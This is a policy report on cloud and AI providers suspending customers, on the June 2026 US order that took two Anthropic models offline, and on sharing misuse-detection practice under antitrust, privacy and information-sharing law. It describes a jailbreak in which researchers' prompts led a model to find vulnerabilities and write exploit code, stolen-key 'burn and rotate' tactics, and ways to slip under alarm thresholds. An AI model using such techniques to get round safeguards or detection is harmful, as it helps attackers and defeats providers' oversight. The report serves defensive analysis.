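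Parler also claimed that AWS wanted to help Twitter, where users had posted similar things. AWS answered that it did not yet host Twitter's main service, although it had signed a contract in December to do so. The judge found no evidence that the two had worked together. Parler made no free-speech claim under the US Constitution, which restricts governments, not private companies. The judge was ruling only on an emergency request, before the two sides had exchanged evidence, and did not dismiss Parler's underlying claims.

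Parler told the court that losing AWS's services threatened it with "extinction". On the day of the ruling, it had only a bare-bones site that relied on a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). Although Parler needed ordinary servers rather than scarce accelerators, it could not replace AWS in eleven days.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, September 2025

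Microsoft had much less information when it investigated the Israeli military's use of Azure. Employees and members of the public were worried that the military was using Microsoft's technology to target civilians in Gaza. The company interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and hired an outside firm to help. Microsoft (2025) reported in May that it had found no evidence of such use, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud supplied by other companies.

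On 6 August the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Azure to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The digital-rights group EFF identifies the intelligence unit as Unit 8200. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and on 15 August the company announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

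Smith wrote that Microsoft had never looked at the ministry's files because it had promised its customers privacy. The reviewers instead used Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and employees' messages. These showed that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. Such records can show how much data a customer stores and where, but not whether the files are recordings of phone calls. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access.

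The first review was therefore weak evidence that the ministry had kept to the terms. Microsoft had looked only where its promises allowed, and it found signs of a breach after journalists told it what to look for. A provider that relies on outsiders in this way will mostly catch customers who interest journalists or whose own staff reveal what they are doing.

The ministry had a few days' warning. A senior Microsoft executive told it of the findings late in the previous week, according to an extract from the Guardian's report published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Smith wrote that Microsoft had reviewed the decision with the ministry, but he did not mention any appeal to an independent body. Intelligence sources cited in the same extract said the unit planned to move its data to AWS. Amazon did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment. If the unit did move,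 Microsoft's refusal made the surveillance less convenient but did not end it.

### The US government and two Anthropic models, June 2026

In June 2026 the US government made the decision, and cloud providers only helped to carry it out. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

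Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials on 11 June, according to media reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that it had 90 minutes to comply.

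Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Identity checks on business customers would not have solved this, because the order applied to each person typing a prompt. An American bank that can prove who owns it may still employ hundreds of engineers on temporary visas.

Access through cloud platforms ended too. Anthropic asked AWS to revoke both models for all users in all regions, according to a copy of AWS's notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Customers could still use Anthropic's other models on Bedrock. Both models were off worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. The institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because inspectors track goods by serial number. But here the government had a chokepoint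 without any physical goods to track. The order was easy to enforce on everyone because people could reach the models only through Anthropic and a few cloud platforms, although it was impossible to enforce on foreigners alone.

### The evidence and the law behind the June order

The two sides disagree about the evidence. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found the bypass and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its faults. Anthropic later tested weaker models from three developers. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all could reproduce the code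 for exploiting one.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He said a testing centre elsewhere in the department did such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre have since agreed that both the old and the new safeguards are extremely strong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it tested, so others can repeat the comparison, whereas Kessler gave the committee nothing as specific.

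Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately notify a company that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such letters usually concern sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Unlike an export licence, the letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

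Lawyers doubted that export law covered the case. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from everywhere. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as sending it abroad, but someone who uses Fable sees only its answers, not its parameters or code. Commerce has long viewed cloud computing as a service, which also counts against the order.

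The government's likely reply is that outsiders can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this to a skilled engineer laboriously reconstructing the original code from finished software. Export law doesn't treat giving such software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the possibility of copying a model seems a weak basis for the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and considered the legal authority plausible but the facts murky.

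No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026), but it dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington to negotiate.

On 26 June, Commerce let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, and the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod confirmed the same day that it worked on Bedrock (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

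### Protecting customers from bad decisions

AWS wrote the policy that Parler broke, judged the breach and imposed the penalty. The policy banned content that was abusive, obscene or "otherwise objectionable", a phrase broad enough to cover something on almost any large website. One defence of this power is that businesses should be free to choose their customers. The judge in Seattle added that forcing AWS to host violent posts would leave it unable to stop its services from promoting violence. Freedom to choose customers is a good defence when a refused customer can go elsewhere, but it is much weaker when the customer is a developer that needs tens of thousands of linked chips and can't easily find them elsewhere.

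Political pressure is harder to rule out when officials keep their reasons private. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied that the June order was connected to that dispute. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked in the same administration, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thought that a legitimate security concern might lie behind the order and that Europeans should not take it for a deliberate "kill switch" against them. A published explanation would have let outsiders judge between these readings. Officials could have said how dangerous the technique was and what Anthropic had to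 fix without revealing the prompts.

Informal requests leave even less to examine. Officials also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to the German broadcaster DW. A company that agrees to such a request has no order to challenge in court, and its customers may never learn why they have to wait. The government's process for sharing new models before launch is officially voluntary, but companies are under pressure to follow it. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's release if they did not.

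Mistakes are likely even when everyone acts in good faith. In the earlier illustration of workload classification, a provider that closed an account after every alarm would cut off four lawful businesses, even after ruling out small workloads. Asking each customer about the workload would probably resolve most of the false alarms within a day or two, at little cost.

Users who depend on the customer can also suffer. If a provider closed the account of a reseller with 100 start-ups to stop one of them, it would cut off the other 99. In the Fable case, Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using the model. They could probably have moved most of their work to another model with a week's notice, but they had a few hours at most. Anthropic could not have warned them sooner because it had not known either.

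Notice can also help a criminal, who may delete evidence or copy a model to another cloud after learning that the provider is suspicious. US law forbids banks from telling customers that they have been reported for suspicious activity, and similar secrecy for cloud providers would often conflict with giving notice and publishing reasons. The right amount of notice depends on how urgent the danger is. If a customer's machines are attacking a hospital, the provider should stop them first and explain afterwards. If a developer may not have filed the right form before a training run, the provider has time to ask, and can throttle the developer's service to put pressure on it if it doesn't answer.

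An emergency suspension would do less damage if it expired after a few days unless somebody confirmed it. The provider could also preserve the customer's files during the suspension. A developer can rent other chips, perhaps after a delay, but would lose months of work if the only copy of a half-trained model were lost.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants the government to have proportionate remedies of this kind and a standard process for evaluating security risks. Stan reported that Microsoft's president also thought Washington was right to act on the concern about Fable but had used the wrong tool. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

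Proportionate remedies need some agreed measure of severity. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate ways around a model's safeguards. It would score how much more an attacker could do with a technique than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. The scores would depend on who assigned them, and developers have reason to score problems in their own models low.

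An appeal is useful only if it is quick. Parler got a decision ten days after it sued, which is fast for a court, but it was offline the whole time. Legion never got a decision. A provider could have each decision reviewed within a day or two by a senior employee who took no part in it, and could offer large customers an outside arbitrator. In appeals against government orders, a judge would need to see the secret evidence, because a ruling based only on public documents would not test the government's main argument.

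The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies, including cloud hosts, to give specific reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal content or content that breaks their terms. The act was written with posts and files in mind, so it is less clear that it would help a developer whose provider objected to a training run.

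## The argument for sharing misuse-detection practice

A customer who loses an account at one cloud provider can open one at another, and the new provider won't know what the old one found. Providers could share how they detect misuse, which traces to look for, or which customers they have turned away. The case for sharing is much stronger for some of this information than for the rest.

### Methods, threat indicators and identities

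A method is a way of detecting misuse. For example, one provider could tell others that thieves often switch on a model the account's owner has never used, and explain how to set an alert for that. A threat indicator is a technical trace of a particular attack, such as the internet address from which a thief used a stolen key. Sharing a customer's identity means telling other providers the name of a person or company so they can consider refusing that customer too.

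| What providers share | Example | How long it stays useful | Who suffers if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | An alert for accounts that switch on a new model and spend ten times their usual amount within an hour | Often months or years | Customers of any provider that adopts a bad rule |
| Threat indicators | An internet address, or the exact wording of a prompt that gets round a safeguard | Hours to months | Innocent people who share the address or use similar wording |
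| Customer identities | "We closed Lakeside Analytics' account" | Years | The named customer, possibly at every provider |

Detection methods usually stay useful longer than indicators because they can rely on things attackers find hard to change. An attacker can get a new address in minutes but may need weeks to rewrite the software behind an attack.

The argument for a shared forum has four premises:

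1. Each provider sees only part of a misuser's activity.
2. Misusers move to the provider with the weakest checks.
3. Good detection methods cost a lot to develop and little to copy.
4. No single firm gains enough from a new method to pay for it alone.

If all four premises are true, providers that share through a forum should detect more misuse than they would separately. But the premises support different kinds of sharing, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

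### Activity split between providers

Suppose a group wants help breaking into a company's network. In one week it sends 60 suspicious requests to hosted models, 20 through each of three providers. Each provider alerts its staff when a customer reaches 25, so nobody notices, even though the combined count is well above that threshold.

Sharing methods would not fix this. Even if all three providers installed the same excellent software, each would still count only 20 requests. They could lower the alarm level from 25 to 20, but then they would investigate many more innocent people. If each provider has 100,000 customers doing ordinary security work, who each send an average of ten suspicious-looking requests a week at random, about five customers per provider would reach 25 in a given week, and about 345 would reach 20. The group could also get under the lower level by adding a fourth provider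 and sending only 15 requests to each.

Pooled counts separate the group from innocent customers much better. A security firm that used all three providers at the ordinary rate would average 30 requests a week, so the combined alarm level would have to be higher than 25. At a level of 60, the group would still set off the alarm, but only about one such firm in a million would do so in a given week.

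To add up their counts, the providers need something that connects the three accounts, such as the same payment card, internet address or unusual prompt. This is an argument for sharing threat indicators. Sharing names would work only if the group gave the same name each time. If the group changed its name, card, address and wording at every provider, even shared indicators would leave three unconnected counts of 20. A better detection method could still help by recognising the attack from the content of five requests instead of counting to 25.

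### Whether the same actors appear at several providers

The example assumes that misusers spread their activity across providers. The best-documented cases involve stolen accounts, and they show more clearly that the same techniques are used at several providers than that the same people are using them.

In November 2026, Google Cloud published an account of criminals who use stolen cloud credentials to run models at the victim's expense. According to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), the findings came from incidents at multiple cloud and model providers, with victims in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. In several incidents, the thief used a model service that the victim had never activated. Such use is a good sign of theft, and other providers could easily copy an alert for it.

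One thief used a technique the report called "burn and rotate", which involved creating service accounts (logins meant for software rather than people), deleting each after a short time, and watching the provider's billing page to see how much the victim owed. An alert that counts requests per login would probably miss this, but one that totals each customer's charges should catch it. Other providers could use that lesson without knowing who the thief or the victim was.

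Muncaster reported that Google saw "a diverse set" of criminal groups, some of which specialised in breaking in while others resold the access. A reseller could therefore hold keys to several providers, each stolen by a different thief. But neither Muncaster nor Sugue describes Google tracking one group across several named providers.

Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 also leaves open whether providers need to share misuse-detection practice. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024 and got an order allowing it to seize a website the group depended on. Members then blamed one another, and some apparently emailed Microsoft's lawyers to inform on the rest. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft wrote that the group had broken into accounts with "certain generative AI services",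 which could include other companies' services, but it named only its own. The case also shows that a large provider willing to go to court can disrupt a group without a forum.

Better evidence comes from the cloud-security company Wiz, which describes attackers targeting models on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. Some used a script to test stolen credentials against several AI services and list what each allowed. The script sent no prompts, most likely to avoid detection. In one incident, the attackers also used a free program called OAI Reverse Proxy. The security firm Sysdig explained in 2024 that this program lets someone manage many accounts centrally without exposing the keys. A reseller could use such a program to spread one buyer's requests across several providers, much as in the example, but Wiz's evidence does not show that any buyer's requests were divided in this way.

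### Where misusers go next

People who are refused access to AI still want it. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reports that stolen access went partly to people whose model provider had banned them and to buyers in sanctioned countries. This is evidence that misusers find other ways to get access, but it is weak evidence that they look for the provider with the poorest checks, because these buyers moved to other customers' accounts and thieves may simply use whatever keys they find. Sugue reports that some keys came from public code on GitHub, where their owners had left them by mistake. In such cases the weakest point is a customer, so even a provider with excellent identity checks is exposed.

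Sharing detection methods would help providers that miss misuse because they lack expertise. A small GPU rental firm, for example, might gladly adopt a tested alert for stolen accounts. Sharing methods would do little about providers that profit from not vetting customers, since they could ignore the advice or stay out of the forum. Sharing the names of refused customers has the same limitation, because those customers would go to providers that don't check the list.

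### Who pays for detection

Some methods are easy to copy. The workload classifier that Rahman and Tajdari tested, for example, uses readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide. Prompt screening is harder to transfer, because a classifier trained on one model's traffic may work badly on another's, and the best training examples are real customers' prompts, which the provider may have promised to keep private. A provider that adopts either method also needs people to investigate the alarms.

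Suppose a misuse-detection method costs $5 million to develop and $300,000 to adapt to each provider's systems. If ten providers each developed their own, they would spend at least $50 million. Sharing one method would reduce the total to $8 million, with $5 million for development and $3 million for adaptation. Sharing would not reduce the cost of staff to investigate alarms, which might be another $1 million a year for each provider.

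The same figures illustrate the incentive problem. If the method is worth $1 million to each provider, it is worth $10 million to all ten, but none would spend $5 million on it alone. Economists call this a public-good problem, and joint funding is a common solution.

However, large providers already have reasons to detect stolen accounts on their own. A customer with a fraudulent bill of $1 million may refuse to pay it, or leave. Google also sells security services and advertises them through its research, which extends to misuse of other companies' AI tools (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). Providers have less incentive to detect misuse when the victims are not their customers. If a fraudster rents a server to write scam messages, the provider still gets paid and the victims bear the loss. A forum could therefore add most by sharing methods for detecting this kind of misuse, but its members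 also have the least reason to pay for those methods.

A forum must also work fast enough for its purpose. The theft that produced more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours averaged at least 17 a second. A working group that meets once a month could use such a case to improve everyone's methods, but to stop the theft, providers would need software that exchanges indicators within minutes. Companies can also spread methods by publishing them, as Google and Sysdig do with much of what they learn, so a forum is more useful for sharing details that would help attackers if they were public.

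### Antitrust

Antitrust law covers agreements between competing cloud providers or competing AI developers. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal without further inquiry. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

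The antitrust risk depends on what the companies exchange. American Action Forum, a think tank, cites Agri Stats, an information service for meat processors that recently settled a case with the Justice Department. The department alleged that the service circulated sensitive data that helped producers raise prices and cut output. An alert about stolen keys contains no such data. Pooled records of each customer's compute use would be riskier, because they could show a provider which of its rivals' customers are growing and how much spare capacity those rivals have.

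In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, and that the agreement was largely reached on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say this would make subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

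The suit has little bearing on whether companies can legally share detection methods, because telling a competitor how to spot a stolen key does not delay anyone's next model. But it shows that public statements alone can get competitors sued, which will worry company lawyers. Just Security reports that these lawyers already find the law too unclear to let security researchers contact their counterparts at other companies, and that small start-ups can least afford the legal reviews.

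The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) added to the uncertainty by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration, without replacing them. The free-market group CEI has asked the agencies to cover AI safety and security in new guidelines. The agencies were working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

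In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether an agreement between AI firms to slow or coordinate releases would need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether such cooperation fits within existing law or requires clearer guidance from regulators. This is a harder case than sharing detection practice, so if ordinary antitrust law can handle a joint slowdown, it can probably handle an exchange of security alerts. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Lawfare still favours safe harbours from Congress, or confirmation from the agencies that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

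A broad antitrust exemption looks unlikely. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. A narrower proposal may do better. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a bipartisan Senate bill from July that would exempt AI laboratories only when they share threat information. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill. If a forum on misuse also discussed how fast its members should release models, it would expose its detection work to the legal risk of the slowdown debate.

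Antitrust is a more serious obstacle to sharing customers' identities. If competing providers agree to refuse the same company, a court could find that this is a group boycott, and it may treat some boycotts as harshly as price-fixing. The usual precaution is for each provider to decide independently, but independence is hard to prove if every member refuses a customer on the day its name appears on a list.

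### Privacy and shared blacklists

Privacy law poses the fewest problems for sharing methods, because a provider can explain an alert without mentioning any customer. Sharing indicators, such as internet addresses, is harder. Under the EU's data protection law, these addresses can be personal data, so a provider needs a legal ground for sharing them, which protecting a network can supply. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when a service may disclose the contents of its users' communications. Congress wrote the law in 1986, and how it applies to prompts sent to an AI model is less certain than how it applies to email.

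Providers can avoid much of the difficulty by sharing the address or the pattern of requests but not the conversation. They could also compare their lists using private set intersection, which hides the entries that don't match. Neither measure helps if the conversation is the only useful evidence.

A shared blacklist spreads one provider's mistake to the others. Suppose five providers each have a 1% chance of wrongly closing a customer's account in a year, and their mistakes are independent. A customer that uses all five has a one in ten billion chance of losing every account by mistake. If each provider automatically copied the others' closures, a single mistake would close all five accounts, and the risk would rise to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

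One precedent is Mastercard's list of merchants whose card-processing accounts banks have closed for reasons such as fraud. A merchant stays on the list for five years and may struggle to find another bank to process its card payments. Being on a similar list shared by cloud providers could be worse for an AI developer, because so few companies supply compute at the largest scale.

If an account is stolen, a blacklist could punish the victim instead of the thief. The account is still in the victim's name, so a provider that reported the customer behind 500,000 suspicious requests would be reporting the company whose account was stolen.

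Supporters of shared lists could reply that a listing need only prompt a closer look at the customer. Each provider would then check the evidence itself, entries would expire, and customers could challenge them. These safeguards would prevent many of the errors but make the list slower and more expensive to use. Such a list makes most sense for a few customers with a well-documented history of serious misuse.

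### Leaks and lawsuits

Sharing detection methods can also help misusers evade them. If the group in the example learned that the alarm level was 25, it could send 24 requests to each provider, 72 in total, without setting off an alarm. The number is more likely to leak if more companies know it. Providers can reduce the damage by sharing the general method while choosing their own alarm levels and changing them from time to time.

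However, attackers learn a lot without leaks. The "burn and rotate" thief watched the billing page, and the attackers Wiz described tested credentials quietly before using them. Secrecy is most valuable for weaknesses that attackers haven't found and defenders can't quickly fix. An alert for a model that the account owner never switched on should still be useful after thieves learn about it, because they would have to look for accounts where the model is already running.

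Sharing can lead to lawsuits. A customer might sue if a false accusation led to the loss of its account, and a victim might sue a provider that received a warning and did nothing. Providers can reduce the first risk by reporting only what they can prove, such as "This address sent 20 requests for login-stealing code on Tuesday", rather than calling the customer a criminal, which they may be unable to prove. The second risk may discourage a provider from joining, because it would then receive warnings it could be sued for ignoring. A US law from 2015 deals with both risks, but only for some kinds of misuse.

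### What the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act covers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of cyber threats with the US government or with one another. This protection covers antitrust claims, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains. Companies must first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. The act does not require companies to share information or act on warnings.

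The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) are broad enough to include many detection methods, because a defensive measure can be a technique or signature that detects a known or suspected threat. Customers' identities are less clearly covered. A name might qualify if it is necessary to identify a threat, but the act expressly does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists.

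Whether AI misuse falls within the act depends on its target. The act defines a "cybersecurity threat" as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of such a system or its information. An action that only breaks a consumer term of service doesn't count. The table gives the most natural reading for several kinds of misuse.

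| Activity | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model with a stolen key | Yes | The thief is using a computer system without permission |
| Using a hosted model to plan an attack on a company's network | Probably | The attack threatens a computer system, even if the attacker pays for the model |
| Getting round safeguards to make sexual images of celebrities | Doubtful | The harm is to people, and the safeguard does not protect a system or its data |
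| Asking a model for help with a biological weapon | Probably not | No computer system is under attack |
| Writing scam messages with an open-weight model on rented machines | Only in part | Messages that steal passwords count; a fake investment offer probably does not |
| Training a prohibited model | No | Breaking a rule about training does not itself attack a system |

A provider could share details of Storm-2139's stolen keys under the act, but it would have much less protection if it shared the prompts the group's members used to make sexual images. The act is therefore a good legal basis for work on stolen accounts and cyberattacks, but a poor one for a forum that covers every serious misuse of AI.

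Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. He still wants Congress to update them for threats like distillation attacks, which use a model's answers to copy its abilities. The current definitions fit these attacks poorly because the attacker may be a paying customer who hasn't broken into any system.

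### Whether the act survives December 2026

The act's original ten-year term ended in September 2025. Congress has since extended it for short periods through government funding bills, with several lapses in between. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap bill, which would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the act again. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the act would expire on 11 December unless Congress acted. On 7 December the White House had told regulators to encourage companies to share threat information voluntarily (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

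A longer renewal of the information sharing law has wide support. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension into the defence bill, arguing that AI lets attackers exploit software weaknesses at machine speed. The House version of the bill included one, but the Senate version did not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The main opponent is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and wants the law to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Matishak expects Senator Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, to take over the committee in 2027.

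Daniel told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, but he said the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Established groups already have contracts and working habits, whereas a new forum on AI misuse would have to persuade each member's lawyers while the act's future was in doubt. A Senate bill from late 2025 would retroactively protect companies that shared information during that autumn's lapse, but Congress has not passed it.

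## Industry bodies that could host the sharing

Several organisations already bring AI and cloud companies together to work on security. Their members have signed contracts and know one another, so an existing organisation could start sharing misuse-detection practices sooner than a new one could. However, none exists mainly to help cloud providers detect misuse by customers, and each would have to change to take that on.

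### What a host needs

Membership matters most. AWS, Microsoft and Google would have to take part, but so would the small GPU rental firms that refused customers can turn to. Members also need a channel they trust with information they would never publish, and written rules, acceptable to their lawyers, about what competitors may tell each other.

The host needs technical staff to test detection methods and remove customers' data from reports. It also needs some independence from its largest members, since smaller ones will withhold information if they suspect their rivals of running the forum for commercial advantage. Outsiders can't tell whether the sharing detects any misuse unless the host publishes some account of the results.

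There are six main candidates. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) publishes security guidance and keeps a public registry of cloud providers' security assessments. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for six large AI developers. Technology companies in the Coalition for Secure AI write open guidance on protecting AI systems. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposal from August 2026 for confidential reports of AI incidents. The other two are US government projects: a planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), and Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

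| Body | Members | Confidential channel | Legal cover of its own | Technical staff | Independence from the largest members | Public account of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Broad, including small providers and auditors | Mostly working groups that publish their output | Little | Mostly volunteers | Fair | Registry of assessments, with little on misuse |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large firms | Working since 2025 | A signed agreement with antitrust safeguards | Mostly members' experts | Poor | General statements without figures |
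| Coalition for Secure AI | Mostly large technology and security firms | Little; it works in the open | Rules of its host, a standards body | Members' engineers | Fair | Published guidance |
| SAFE | Backed by more than 120 organisations | Proposed | None yet | Undecided | Good on paper | Guidance proposed |
| AI-ISAC | Undecided | Planned | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers, infrastructure operators, open-source groups | For software flaws | Unclear | Federal agencies and companies | Led by government | Unclear |

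### The Cloud Security Alliance

The CSA started its AI Safety Initiative in December 2023 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners. Mackie (2023), in *Cloud Security Alliance Launches AI Safety Effort*, reported that more than 1,500 experts were taking part in four working groups, on risk, governance, controls and organisations' responsibilities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also participated. A CSA paper from August 2023 had described how criminals could use ChatGPT to look for targets, write phishing messages and produce malware that keeps changing its form. The CSA was therefore considering misuse before the initiative began, though mainly to advise the companies that criminals might attack.

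In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) launched the CSAI Foundation, a charity whose mission is "Securing the Agentic Control Plane". IT Brief New Zealand's *Cloud Security Alliance launches CSAI for agentic AI* (2026) explains that this covers AI agents' identities, permissions and behaviour, and that the foundation took over work that grew out of the AI Safety Initiative. The foundation now has seven programmes and an advisory committee with people from AI laboratories, cloud providers and government. Its AI Risk Observatory, which tracks how agents behave and fail, comes closest to a forum on misuse, but accidental failures, such as an agent deleting its owner's files, are a different problem from deliberate misuse, such as a customer using an agent to break into a hospital.

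The CSA's most useful asset may be its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of measures organisations should take to secure AI systems, first released in July 2025 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 security domains and comes with materials for auditors. The domains range from encryption and data-centre security to model security, but none is specifically for misuse by customers.

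Some of the controls still touch on it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), released on 22 June, include three that bear on hosted models:

- Under AIS-08, auditors inspect "abuse detection" on the interfaces through which customers send requests, and confirm that the provider automatically slows or blocks suspicious traffic.
- Under AIS-09, they check that the provider detects prompts designed to manipulate a model, and tracks how often it finds them.
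- Under AIS-10, they check that the provider regularly tests for harmful or malicious outputs.

An auditor could test AIS-08 by sending 1,000 requests a minute from a new account and checking whether the provider slows it down. A provider that passes this test would probably have noticed the thief who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, about the same rate. But it could still miss a group that sends 20 requests a week for help breaking into a network, and it would do nothing about a fraudster who runs an open-weight model on a rented server.

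The other two controls deal mainly with how a system responds to a bad prompt, and much less with the customer who wrote it. A provider could block 50 malware requests from one account and score well without ever checking who owns the account. So the matrix mostly covers the security of AI systems, including those that customers build, with some coverage of misuse where an attack on a model is also misuse of it.

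The CSAI Foundation is also writing a Catastrophic Risk Annex to the matrix, which it says covers loss of human oversight, uncontrolled system behaviour and other large, irreversible harms. Qualified outside experts can join the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) group drafting the annex's controls. The work began in June 2026 and should finish in December 2027, when a report on the state of these controls will follow pilot audits. The annex too is mostly about AI systems going wrong, but it shows that the CSA can extend the matrix beyond ordinary security in about 18 months.

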